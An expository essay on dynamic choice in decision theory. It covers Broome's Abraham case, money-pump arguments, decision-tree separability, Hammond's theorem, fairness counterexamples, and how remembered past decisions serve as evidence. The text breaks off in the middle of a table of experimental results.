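# How an agent's memory of past decisions constrains its present options

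## How a past decision can bear on a present one

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with choices an agent makes in sequence. An agent facing a later choice usually has some record of the earlier ones, in memory or in writing, and often seems less free than an agent who faces the same options with no history. Philosophers, economists and game theorists disagree about when it is actually less free, and much of their disagreement shows up even in a story about one man making two decisions.

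John Broome's *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001) discusses the story of Abraham, whom God commands to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Abraham can stay at home, set out and then turn back at the foot of the mountain, or go through with the sacrifice. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving one's son are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Abraham therefore seems free to set out, and when he faces the same choice at the foot of the mountain, he seems free to turn back. But by then he has badly damaged the trust between father and son, and Broome judges turning back "definitely worse than never having set out at all", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Abraham can thus make two choices, each of which he could defend, and end up with a worse outcome than if he had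 stayed at home.

The three outcomes need labels:

- A: Abraham stays at home, and Isaac lives and still trusts him.
- A-: Abraham sets out and turns back, and Isaac lives but trusts him far less.
- B: Abraham obeys God and sacrifices Isaac.

Abraham prefers A to A- because A- is just a worse version of A, but he has no preference between B and either of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the story works as long as a reasonable person could not tell how the two values compare, even if they are not really incommensurable.

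### Four ways a past decision can matter

Setting out changed Abraham's options. He can no longer get A, and taking Isaac home now means taking home a boy who is wary of him. This effect doesn't depend on any record of the decision, so A would still be unavailable if Abraham forgot the whole journey. The effect is uncontroversial, since any sensible account of choice lets an agent's options depend on what has already happened.

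A past decision can also carry information. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, consider a chief executive who can fund a project in two rounds, each costing 1 unit. The finished project returns 4 if conditions turn out good and nothing if they turn out bad. An executive who funds the first round and then stops has lost 1 whatever the conditions were, when doing nothing would have cost 0. This need not be a sign of incompetence. Suppose good and bad conditions were equally likely at the start, and she expected to learn the truth after the first round. Half the time she would continue and gain 2, and half the time she would stop and lose 1, for an average gain of half a unit, so she was right to start and also right to stop once she learned that conditions were bad.

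If more than two thirds of a large population of identical firms invest and then pull back, no news arriving in between could make that behaviour rational. (At exactly two thirds, the firms that stop lose 1 each and the rest gain at most 2 each, so the average gain is at most zero.) Below that limit, someone who sees only the two decisions can infer that some news probably arrived between them, and an executive who has forgotten the details could infer the same from her own files.

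Nothing like this happens to Abraham, because he knows at home everything he will know at the mountain, including how Isaac will feel about the trip. Gustafsson (2022) allows, in a footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that a record of past choices might also help an agent predict its later ones. But at the foot of the mountain Abraham has only one choice left, so he has no later choices to predict.

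Perhaps, though, Abraham left home with a plan to obey. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes plans as settling practical issues, raising questions about means, and filtering the answers to those questions. An agent who reopened every settled matter at every step would get little use out of planning. But Broome thinks that having settled something is not itself a reason to go on with it. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, you would now have a reason in favour and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could bring that about, and calls this the bootstrapping objection. The Abraham story is in the same chapter and is a hard case for Broome too, because he has to explain what is wrong with turning back without saying that Abraham's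 intention gave him a reason to continue.

Finally, by setting out, Abraham turned down A, which he could have had. This is a fact only about how he reached the mountain. Gustafsson considers such a rejected option "just a sunk cost", but others think it matters a good deal.

A variant of the story helps to separate these effects. Suppose an angel had carried Abraham and Isaac to the mountain in their sleep, and Isaac woke up trusting his father just as little. This Abraham also faces A- and B, with A out of reach. Few people would fault him for taking Isaac home. He never turned A down, he made no plan, and his being at the mountain is no evidence of anything he once thought or knew. The Abraham who walked there has the same two options with the same consequences, so if he is any less free, the difference must lie in the information his decision carries, the plan it created or the option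 it rejected. These can guide him only if he remembers them or has a written record of them, because he cannot deliberately hold himself to a decision he doesn't know he made.

### Trees, gaps and money pumps

Decision theorists draw such cases as a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. Each point where the agent or chance settles something is a node. Abraham's tree has two nodes, both of them his own choices:

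```
home --- stay ------> A
  |
  +----- set out ---> mountain --- turn back ---> A-
                         |
                         +-------- sacrifice ---> B
```

This small tree is troublesome because of the relation between B and the other two outcomes. X ≿ Y means that an agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold, and has a preferential gap if neither holds. The two conditions can look alike in a single choice because the agent may pick either option in both cases, so philosophers test for the difference by improving one option slightly.

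Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to one pot settles the first choice, but adding a dollar to the egg may well leave the agent as torn as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells a better-known example from Joseph Raz, in which a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one. An agent has incomplete preferences if it has at least one gap like these, where it prefers neither option and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice.

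This is partly a matter of definition. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap must survive at least some small changes for the worse, because a gap that any change would break makes no practical difference and might as well count as indifference. The test also rests on assumptions about the chooser. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which the test reveals incomplete preferences, and argue that it need not show any obstacle to choosing rationally.

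Abraham's trip to the mountain and back is a dominated sequence, meaning a series of choices whose result is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than a result it could have had. The executive's investment only looks like one. De Oliveira and Lamba call it "apparently dominated", because a rule of never starting would have saved the 1 unit in the bad cases only by giving up the gains in the good ones. Agents can also end up with dominated strategies for reasons other than gaps. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows this for agents who judge risky prospects by something other than expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Jaffray's remedy is a form of cooperation between the agent's successive selves.

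A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, through a dominated sequence. In Gustafsson's opening example, a university dean has three contracts for a candidate. She holds the full professorship but prefers the better-paid assistant post. She also prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. She pays $20 for each swap, so after three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson adds that such a case counts against her preferences only if she knows every offer in advance. A loss to someone who knows more than she does would be little evidence against them.

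Abraham's tree becomes a money pump if trades replace the journey. The agent owns A, is offered B in exchange for it, and is then offered A- in exchange for B. Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson names it the Single-Souring Money Pump. Because there is a gap on both occasions, the agent might accept both trades and finish with A-, but it could also refuse either one without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and notes that it would make a poor business, since the exploiter may end up having only swapped B for A. Abraham's preferences likewise allow the bad result without requiring it. Once he is at the mountain, anything that keeps him from that result has to come from outside his preference between the two options in front of him.

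### Judging in advance and judging on the spot

Whether turning back is a mistake depends on the point from which one judges it. Judging ex ante means judging from before the first choice, where Abraham can compare whole policies. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an action to every state of information the agent may be in. Abraham has four policies, two of which keep him at home and differ only in what he would have done at the mountain, so both give him A. Setting out and sacrificing gives B. Setting out and turning back gives A-. He prefers A to A- and can get A by staying home, so he can rule out setting out and turning back before he makes his first choice.

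At the mountain he compares only A- and B, and neither is ruled out. Turning for home is therefore permissible if he judges his options there, although it would be ruled out if he judged them in advance.

So far Abraham has remembered leaving home. The standard way of saying what that involves comes from game theory, where Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, put it as follows. A history h is the sequence of moves, by the agent or by chance, that leads to some point in the tree. An information set is a group of histories that the agent cannot tell apart when its turn comes. The agent's experience at h, written exp(h), is the list of information sets it has met and actions it has taken along the way, ending with the set it is in now. A decision problem has perfect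 recall if, for any two histories h and h′ in the same information set,

exp(h) = exp(h′).

In plain words, when an agent with perfect recall cannot tell two histories apart, those histories must contain the same situations faced and the same actions taken. Any failure of this is imperfect recall. (One odd kind, absentmindedness, is being unable to tell a decision point from an earlier one on the same path.)

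For example, suppose chance decides whether the angel comes, and Abraham stands at the foot of the mountain unable to tell whether he walked or flew. His experience is (home, set out, mountain) if he walked, but only (mountain) if he flew. The two histories are in the same information set but involve different experiences, so he has imperfect recall. This limits the policies available to him, because Piccione and Rubinstein require a policy (which they call a "strategy") to assign a single action to each information set. He therefore cannot adopt the rule "go on if I walked, turn back if I flew", even if he finds it sensible.

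The definition concerns which histories the agent can tell apart, and a failing memory is only one possible reason why it can't. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests but cannot pass on everything they know. They also rule out external aids, because a diary entry reading "left home at dawn" would let Abraham tell the two histories apart. He would then have perfect recall again in the formal model, however bad his memory was.

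An agent's judgement in advance can conflict with its judgement on the spot for two unrelated reasons: imperfect recall and incomplete preferences. If an agent maximizes expected utility and has perfect recall, the plan that was best ex ante is still best at every node it reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein find that the two judgements can conflict if the agent maximizes expected utility but has imperfect recall. The judgements also conflict for Abraham in Broome's original story, who has perfect recall but incomplete preferences.

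### Five views

There are five main views of how Abraham's past decisions would bear on what he should do next if he were back at the foot of the mountain with his memory intact.

- Only the options ahead count, a principle that decision theorists call separability, so he may turn back or go on just as if the angel had brought him.
- Remembered choices are evidence, and the fact that he set out matters only as far as it teaches him something about what he knew, what he valued or what he will do.
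- Rejected options rule out worse ones: he passed up A, so he may not now settle for A-.
- Decisions and plans bind, so that if he left home resolved to obey, the resolution itself favours going on, even though his present preferences would let him turn back.
- The best plan made in advance settles the choice, and he should do at the mountain whatever the best policy, judged from home, assigns to that point.

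The views that appeal to rejected options, to binding plans and to the best advance policy all imply that Abraham should go through with the killing if he set out intending to obey, but that he may take his son home if the angel carried him there.

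## The view that only the options ahead count

If only the options ahead count, Abraham may go home whether he walked to the mountain or woke up there. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. In his version, whether an option at a node is rational does not depend on parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach from there.

Under this view, an agent can still use its memory to work out what state the world is in, which offers are still to come and how it will probably respond to them. The chief executive who stops funding a project because of what she learned after the first round is acting on what lies ahead of her. Separability excludes only the case where two agents have exactly the same things ahead of them, and one is less free because of how it got there.

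### The past as a sunk cost

Nobody can change the past, and the best defence of separability starts from that fact. A choice affects only what comes after it, so a reason to pick one option over another ought to lie in some difference between what the options lead to. Now take two agents with the same preferences, the same information and the same prospects. Anything that favours an act for one of them favours it for the other, so if one may do it, both may. A critic has to point to something that is not a preference, a piece of information or a prospect, and explain why it should move anyone. (Philosophers who think that rationality concerns only a person at a single moment reach the same place by a shorter route.)

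Gustafsson also argues that the reason for avoiding a course of action can lapse along the way. He makes the point about a different decision tree, but it also applies to Abraham. The only objection to setting out and turning back was that he could do better by staying at home, and that objection no longer applies once he is at the mountain. His decision to set out may now look foolish, but this is a criticism of what he did at home and doesn't determine what he should do next.

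Anyone who disagrees is open to the charge of committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which means letting a cost one can't recover influence what one does next. A man who sits through a terrible film because he paid for the ticket is the usual example. An Abraham who refuses to take Isaac home because he once had something better seems to be making the same mistake. Gustafsson grants that it is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free. But he thinks it need not be irrational to pay for something you can no longer have for free. (Honouring sunk costs might help an agent with a poor memory, but only because past costs carry information, which separability allows the agent to use.)

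The comparison with the cinema is imperfect because the man gains nothing from his habit, whereas an agent with a habit of never accepting a worse version of what it turned down would avoid dominated sequences like Abraham's. A defender of separability can reply that this gives Abraham a reason to acquire the habit at home but no reason to act on it at the mountain.

### Hammond's argument from consequences

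In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond published a formal argument that relies on separability. It rests on a principle he called consequentialism, which says that an agent should choose only by the consequences of its acts. Separability is one part of this principle. As Hammond restates it in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), an agent that reaches a node faces a new "continuation" tree starting there, and it may drop whatever it had planned before. Hammond also holds that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant to the consequences" of acceptable behaviour, as quoted in McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

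Hammond illustrates the kind of mistake he means with a story from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. It shouldn't matter whether he buys the two things together or one after the other.

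Many people have preferences that make it impossible to satisfy both requirements. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and uses a lottery with 100 tickets:

- Most people would take $1 million for certain over an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Most people would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million.

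Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, describes a two-stage version faced by Frieda, an agent with these preferences. Frieda first learns whether the winning ticket is among the first 89, which pay the same whatever she chooses. She chooses only if it is one of the other 11. In both problems, she then chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The continuation trees are identical, so separability requires her to choose the same way in both.

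If she takes the million, then in the second problem she started with an 11% chance of $1 million, the gamble she would have rejected if she had chosen in advance. If she takes the risk instead, then in the first problem she gives up a certain million that she wanted. So if she has to treat identical continuations alike, she can't get what she wanted in both problems.

Hammond proves that an agent can meet his requirements in every finite tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy the independence axiom and the sure-thing principle, both of which Frieda violates. The independence axiom requires that the preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of some third thing. The sure-thing principle similarly requires that, if two acts have the same result when an uncertain event doesn't happen, the preference between them depend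 only on their results when it does.

Abraham also fails, because his preferences aren't transitive in Hammond's framework. There, an agent counts as indifferent between two outcomes whenever it may pick either one. Abraham therefore counts as indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-, but he prefers A to A-.

This theorem is powerful, but it is a poor argument for separability because Hammond builds separability into his definition of behaviour. He defines what an agent does at a node by looking only at the continuation tree. The result shows that anyone who accepts separability, and also wants the shape of the tree not to matter, has to give up Frieda's preferences and Abraham's. Someone who finds those preferences reasonable can give up separability instead.

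### The pump against cyclic preferences

Money-pump arguments are meant to close off that escape by showing that the agent loses something it values. The standard target is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In Gustafsson's example, A, B and C are cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. You can't taste a difference of one lump, and you prefer less sugar when you can't taste the difference, so you prefer A to B and B to C. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you have a sweet tooth, so you prefer C to A.

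Suppose that you start with A, and let A- now stand for A minus a small payment. A short-sighted agent treats every offer as if it were the last:

1. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A. The agent prefers C, so it accepts.
2. The exploiter offers B in exchange for C. The agent prefers B, so it accepts.
3. The exploiter offers A- in exchange for B. If the payment is small enough the agent still prefers A- to B, so it accepts.

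The agent has now paid for the cup it started with. The dean's candidate in the first section lost her $60 in the same way.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can do better by using backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, it would take A- over B. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore lead to A-, and the agent prefers C to A-, so it would refuse. Accepting C at the first offer therefore means keeping C, which it prefers to A. The agent makes one trade, ends up with C, and pays nothing.

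For a while many philosophers thought that foresight protected an agent from being money-pumped. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes a pump he found in 1997 that works even on an agent with foresight. The exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, until it has made three offers in all. The agent can predict that it will accept whatever it is offered at the last stage. Each earlier trade it accepts moves its final holding one place further round its cycle of preferences, to something it prefers. It therefore accepts every offer and ends up paying for what it already had.

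Rabinowicz's version asks a lot of the agent's confidence in itself. To work out what would follow a refusal, the agent has to assume that it would go on choosing rationally after having made an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids this with what he calls the Upfront Money Pump, in which accepting any offer ends the game:

```
agent holds A
  |
offer 1 --- accept ---> A-
  |
refuse
  |
offer 2 --- accept ---> B
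  |
refuse
  |
offer 3 --- accept ---> C
  |
  +-------- refuse ---> A
```

At offer 3 the agent would take C over A. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A- and B, so it takes A-. It has paid to keep A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the tree so that the same agent pays more than $1,000,000.

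An agent with a memory seems able to avoid paying by planning to refuse every offer, remembering the plan, and carrying it out. It would be tempted to abandon the plan only at offer 3, where it holds A and would rather have C. If the agent can count on itself to refuse C because it planned to, it knows at offer 1 that refusing leads to A, so it has no reason to pay.

Separability rules out this response. At offer 3, the agent can still get only C or A. An agent with the same preferences who had just arrived there without a plan ought to take C, so the agent with the plan ought to take C too. The other two choices follow from that one.

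Besides appealing to the principle, Gustafsson argues that an agent who keeps to the plan while still preferring C is acting against its own preference, which is irrational. If the agent has instead come to prefer keeping A and its plan to having C and breaking its plan, he asks why it should care about the plan at offer 3, when whatever reasons it had for adopting it no longer apply. He also rejects the defence that the agent simply hates being pumped, because by offer 1 it can already predict that it won't keep A, so it should treat A as a cost that will be sunk.

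That last step works for an agent whose only special concern is to avoid being pumped, because after refusing offer 1 it is out of danger and would go back to trading. But it fails for an agent that sticks to its plans, because that agent correctly predicts that it will keep A. The sunk-cost charge against such an agent amounts to the claim that plans have no authority of their own, which is what is in dispute.

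Rabinowicz also judges each decision by the agent's beliefs and values at the time, and doesn't think rationality requires sticking to a plan. But he draws a different conclusion from this, by comparing an agent over time to a married couple who share their assets but decide separately. The wife ranks three options in the order y, x, z, while her husband would rather have z than y. A trader can use the couple as a money pump although neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and nobody would call either of them irrational. If a person's decisions at different times are as separate as the couple's, a loss spread across them need not show that the person is irrational either.

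This is a difficulty for the money-pump argument, which relies on assessing each choice separately and then faulting the agent for the combined result. Gustafsson replies that he is criticising the preferences, not any of the choices. The agent can't keep A because its preferences are cyclic, and it has the same preferences at every node, unlike the husband and wife. This reply has some force, but it still depends on separability, because without it cyclic preferences alone wouldn't stop the agent from keeping A.

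### The complaint about agents without memory

Readers new to these arguments often complain that the arguments assume an agent with no memory. Someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings could look at all the possible trades, pick an outcome in which she isn't cheated, and stick to it. These readers don't see why it should matter that she sometimes turns down a topping she would prefer.

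The complaint is wrong if taken literally, because the agent in the Upfront Money Pump can have perfect recall and is free to use it to predict what is coming. But the agent is not allowed to let a remembered plan change its choice when everything ahead is the same, and memory has little other use in a decision tree with no uncertainty. The complaint is therefore right that, in this kind of test, a complete record of past decisions is no more useful to the agent than no record at all.

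Defenders of this view usually reply that ignoring the past is a deliberate simplification. The axioms under test concern a preference between two options, with no history and no future, and the money pump is meant to test whether the preferences are rational by themselves. If an agent has to rely on its memory to keep its preferences from ruining it, the preferences were already flawed. Gustafsson says something similar about agents that escape by changing what they prefer: "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments."

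The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the pump takes money from an agent that has cyclic preferences and also obeys separability. An agent with the same preferences that reliably keeps to its plans loses nothing, so either the preferences or separability could be to blame. Isolating the preferences as the cause of the loss requires a separate reason to accept separability, so the argument has to rely on the unchangeable past and the sunk-cost charge.

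### One treat and two children

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina offered a counterexample to separability that doesn't involve exploitation. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses the coin and one child wins. The loser points out that she prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat, and asks her to toss again. Nearly everyone thinks she should refuse.

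Her prospects look the same after the toss as before it, since she can still give the treat to either child or toss the coin. If tossing was the only rational choice the first time, separability makes it the only rational choice now. The same will be true after every later toss, so she will never hand over the treat. The difference seems to be that she has already tossed the coin and remembers doing so.

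In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would be wrong. If the mother tosses again whenever the coin favours the first child, that child's overall chance of the treat falls to a quarter and the other child's rises to three quarters, which undoes the fairness of the first toss. They argue that having had a fair chance benefits a child even if the child loses, and that the mother preserves this benefit by abiding by the result.

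They also describe a case in which foresight makes matters worse. Someone can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whoever wins. The toss is fairer. But once the coin has landed, it can't make anything fairer, and it would be more efficient to give the good to the person left out of the toss. An agent who obeys separability, and cares only about who gets how much from then on, will foresee this and never toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people often use coins to treat each other fairly.

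Defenders of separability usually reply that these examples describe the outcomes in too little detail. "The first child gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the first child gets the treat after a second toss that the loser demanded". If the outcomes include the first toss, the mother's prospects after it differ from her prospects before it, and she can refuse to toss again without violating separability. This reply can be reasonable. For example, Bradley and Stefánsson mention that the winning child may now own the treat. If so, the toss changed the situation in the same uncontroversial way as Abraham's journey damaged his son's trust.

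If an outcome can include any fact about how the agent reached it, separability no longer rules anything out. The cyclic agent at offer 3 can say that it is choosing between A with its plan kept and C with its plan broken, rather than simply between A and C. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* even considers players who care what they or their opponents would have done in parts of the game tree that nobody reached. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that redescribing the outcomes formally satisfies the principle, but they suspect that doing so violates the idea behind the principle.

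Gustafsson's rule for where to stop is that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The mother may then count the first toss if it is reasonable to care about fairness, but the cyclic agent may not count its plan, because Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. This rule keeps the principle of separability from being empty. But before anyone can apply separability, they have to decide which facts about the past a rational agent may care about, and the principle was supposed to settle that.

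Redescription also causes a technical problem for Hammond. His theorem covers an unrestricted range of trees, so the same outcomes must be able to appear in trees of different shapes. The outcome "A-, when I could have had A" makes no sense in a tree where A was never available. The more history an outcome contains, the fewer trees it fits into, and the fewer cases the theorem covers.

The mother's case doesn't show that history always matters. Bradley and Stefánsson see no good reason to reject separability in the case of people who dislike betting on unknown odds. When new information changes which odds are unknown, the earlier plan leaves no benefit like the fair chance each child had, so sticking to it would just mean ignoring what one has learned. They therefore leave open a narrower view, on which the past matters only when a present act would preserve or destroy something valuable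 that the past created.

### Thoma's charge of equivocation

Machina had a more general answer on behalf of agents like Frieda. A risk she has run and survived is, in a phrase that Thoma quotes, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant. Thoma does not take Machina's side, but asks what Frieda's choices are supposed to serve. (Thoma uses "separability" for the condition on preferences that the sure-thing principle expresses, and not for the principle about trees.)

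Hammond wants Frieda to act at each node on her preferences among the prospects open to her then. This makes sense if instrumental rationality, or taking the best means to one's ends, consists in doing well by those preferences. He also wants her to end up with the gamble she would have picked at the outset. That makes sense if the standard is instead her preferences among the prospects she had at the start, and she still has those preferences at the later node. But Frieda does nothing wrong by the first standard when she takes the million, while by the second she should never have taken it. Thoma finds no single standard that supports both demands, so Hammond's argument looks compelling only if one switches standards halfway through. Even if both sets of preferences count, Frieda has a reason to compromise between them, but not to get rid of the preferences that conflict.

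Thoma then tries a third standard, on which only attitudes to outcomes count and preferences among gambles are just means to good outcomes. This standard allows a better complaint. Frieda knows that she will take the million later, so at the start she would pay a small fee to bind herself to the gamble. Whatever ticket comes up, she is worse off by the fee than if she had refused to pay and taken the gamble anyway. She has reason to regret that even if she cares only about money.

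But by the same standard, Frieda can easily avoid the loss. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies and can swap 40 of them for a 50% chance of 100. Swapping and keeping the 40 both seem to serve its desire for cookies, so either choice should be rational. In the same way, Frieda may take the gamble at the later node, even though she happens to prefer the million, and save the fee. She can do this without changing her preferences, so the argument that she must change them fails.

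This is a serious problem for the case against Frieda, but it doesn't help the agent with cyclic preferences. The Upfront Money Pump involves no risk, and at offer 3 the agent prefers one outcome to another. If it turns down C, it acts against that preference, and all sides agree that an agent's choices should serve, among other things, its attitudes to outcomes. Thoma accepts that people who act against such a preference to resist temptation seem irrational at that moment. Permissiveness about risk therefore can't justify turning down C, and the agent still needs its plan to count in the choice.

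### A money pump about ambiguity

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, direct their argument against people who care whether they know the odds, and try to assume as little as possible. Suppose you would rather bet that a fair coin will land heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would also rather bet on tails than on there being no such life. Suppose also that you will learn whether "heads" and "there is life" match, meaning that both are true or both are false.

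If they match, a bet on heads and a bet on life pay out in exactly the same cases, so you will be indifferent between them. If they don't match, a bet on heads pays out exactly when a bet on no life does. If you would like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads when they don't match, your original preference for heads over life will disappear whichever answer you get. If you would like the bet on heads more, your original preference for tails over no life will disappear instead. So you can tell in advance that you will lose one of these preferences.

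Elga and Gustafsson turn this into a money pump. In the version where you will stop preferring heads to life, suppose you hold a very slightly reduced bet on heads. You can pay a small fee to keep it and hear nothing, or you can hear the answer and then choose between keeping it for free and swapping it for a bet on life. After either answer you would swap, because the slight reduction is now enough to make you prefer the bet on life. At the start you don't want to make that swap, so you pay the fee, even though you could have heard the answer and kept your bet for free.

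Elga and Gustafsson don't assume the sure-thing principle, which people who are averse to ambiguity already reject, and they never mention Decision-Tree Separability. But their argument relies on something very like Decision-Tree Separability in two places. First, they assume that once you have learned something, the outcomes in the cases you have ruled out no longer affect your preferences. This is separability for chance events that could have happened but didn't, and someone who agrees with Machina about consumed risks need not accept it. Second, they assume that you will act on your new preference after you hear the answer. If you had decided at the start to keep your bet whatever you heard, and then kept it because of that decision, you would pay nothing.

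## The view that remembered choices are evidence

An agent can accept separability and still let its past decisions affect what it does next, as long as it has forgotten something relevant. People usually decide for reasons, so someone who remembers a decision but not the reasons for it can often work out roughly what they were. This can change what she expects from her present options.

Suppose an executive is considering a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. She orders a forecast that is right 80% of the time, and starts the project only because the forecast is favourable. A year later she has forgotten the forecast, but her files show that she started the project. She knows she wouldn't have started it after an unfavourable forecast, so she can infer that it has an 80% chance of being good.

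Then she gets a new report, which is right 70% of the time, and it is unfavourable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the project is good is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

A newcomer who has read the new report but not the files should put the probability that the project is good at 30%. If finishing costs 1, and the finished project returns 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, it is worth finishing when this probability is above 50%. So the executive should continue, but a newcomer facing the same choice should stop.

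This doesn't violate separability, which applies only to agents with the same information. If the newcomer read the files and knew how the executive makes decisions, he should continue too, even though the original decision wasn't his. If the executive found the forecast she forgot, her probability would still be 63%, because the record of her decision was only a substitute for that forecast.

The record of her decision is a good substitute only if she was selective. If she would have started the project whatever the forecast, the fact that she started is no evidence, and she should agree with the newcomer's 30%. If she starts after every favourable forecast and also after half of the unfavourable ones, the probability given the record is 60%. The new report lowers it to 39%, and she should stop.

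### Inertia and impulsiveness

Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, study a person or firm that remembers its past actions but not the reasons for them. In the working-paper version (2001), they define excess inertia as a higher probability of following old policies than the same agent would have with full recall. They find that an agent responding optimally to its memory loss shows excess inertia in a stable environment and can show excess impulsiveness, a greater tendency to follow new information, in a volatile one.

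A small change to the project example produces both results. Suppose that half of all forecasts are strong, meaning right 95% of the time, and the other half are weak, meaning right 65% of the time. A favourable forecast is still right 80% of the time on average. The executive starts after any favourable forecast, and later gets the same unfavourable report as before. In the stable case, conditions never change. In the volatile case, there is a 40% chance that something has happened since she started to make good and bad conditions equally likely again. Her probability that the project is good, after the unfavourable report, is then:

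| What she remembers | Stable | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| A strong favourable forecast | 89% | 59% |
| A weak favourable forecast | 44% | 38% |
| Only that she started | 63% | 48% |

With full recall, she would finish the project after a strong forecast and stop after a weak one, in both environments. If she remembers only that she started, she has to act on an average of the two forecasts. In the stable environment, the average is high enough that she always finishes, even after a weak forecast. In the volatile environment, it is slightly too low, so she always stops, even if she had excellent reasons to start.

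A policy that has lasted only a short time is also weak evidence. In *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, an earlier version of this work, Welch and Hirshleifer find that this can also make a firm impulsive. They conclude that routines and cultural norms should be more extensive in stable environments.

But the age of a policy can mislead. Suppose the executive in the original example reviews the project every year, gets a new report that is right 70% of the time, and then forgets it. Her probability starts at 80% each year. An unfavourable report lowers it to 63%, so she continues, as she would after a favourable one. Because she continues whether the report is favourable or not, the fact that she continued is no evidence of which kind she received. After ten years her probability is still 80%. If she had remembered every report and the first two had been unfavourable, her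 probability would have fallen to 42% and she would have stopped.

When several people are involved, economists call this pattern an information cascade. Each person copies earlier choices regardless of what they have learned themselves, so their choice gives later people no new information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory. The forgetful executive is in a similar position, except that the earlier choices she copies are her own. She would be wrong to treat ten years of continuing the project as ten independent pieces of evidence for it.

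### Sunk costs as a substitute for memory

People accused of the sunk-cost fallacy may have a similar defence. If you no longer remember why you started something, how much you put into starting it is a clue to how promising it looked.

Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, develop this into a model. An investor estimates that a project is worth X, and can start it at a cost of c₁. If she does, she later learns the cost of finishing it, c₂. An investor who remembers X should finish whenever c₂ is no more than X, and c₁ is irrelevant. An investor who has forgotten X but remembers c₁ should finish whenever

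c₂ ≤ E(X | she chose to start at cost c₁),

where the right-hand side is the average value of the projects she would have been willing to start at that cost.

If starting costs are unrelated to a project's value, a high starting cost makes an agent more selective about what she starts. The projects she starts at a high cost are therefore better on average, and she should be willing to pay more to finish them. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic jet that Britain and France kept funding when it was known to be unprofitable. But if projects that are expensive to start tend to be less profitable in the long run, a high starting cost also gives her a reason not to finish. They call this the pro-rata effect, and either effect can dominate.

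Baliga and Ely prove that this investor's judgement in advance doesn't conflict with her judgement on the spot, even though she has imperfect recall. If she follows the strategy that was best at the outset, she has no reason to depart from it at either stage.

They tested the idea on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with equal probabilities. A student deciding whether to start a project saw two numbers, with the project's true value highlighted. The students made all 20 starting decisions before any of the finishing decisions. When a project came up again, they saw the same two numbers and what they had paid to start, but not which number had been highlighted. They therefore had to rely on memory or inference to know the project's value if one number was 7 and the other 12, but not if the two numbers were the same.

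Nobody should pay 6 to start a project worth 7, because the best possible result is to break even. A student who paid 6 can therefore infer that the project is worth 12, and should finish it even at a cost of 10. A student who paid 1 can't infer anything. The project is worth 9.5 on average, so it isn't worth finishing for 10. When finishing cost 10, the students finished the following shares of their projects:

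| What the student could see | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| The project is worth 12 | 90% | 58% |
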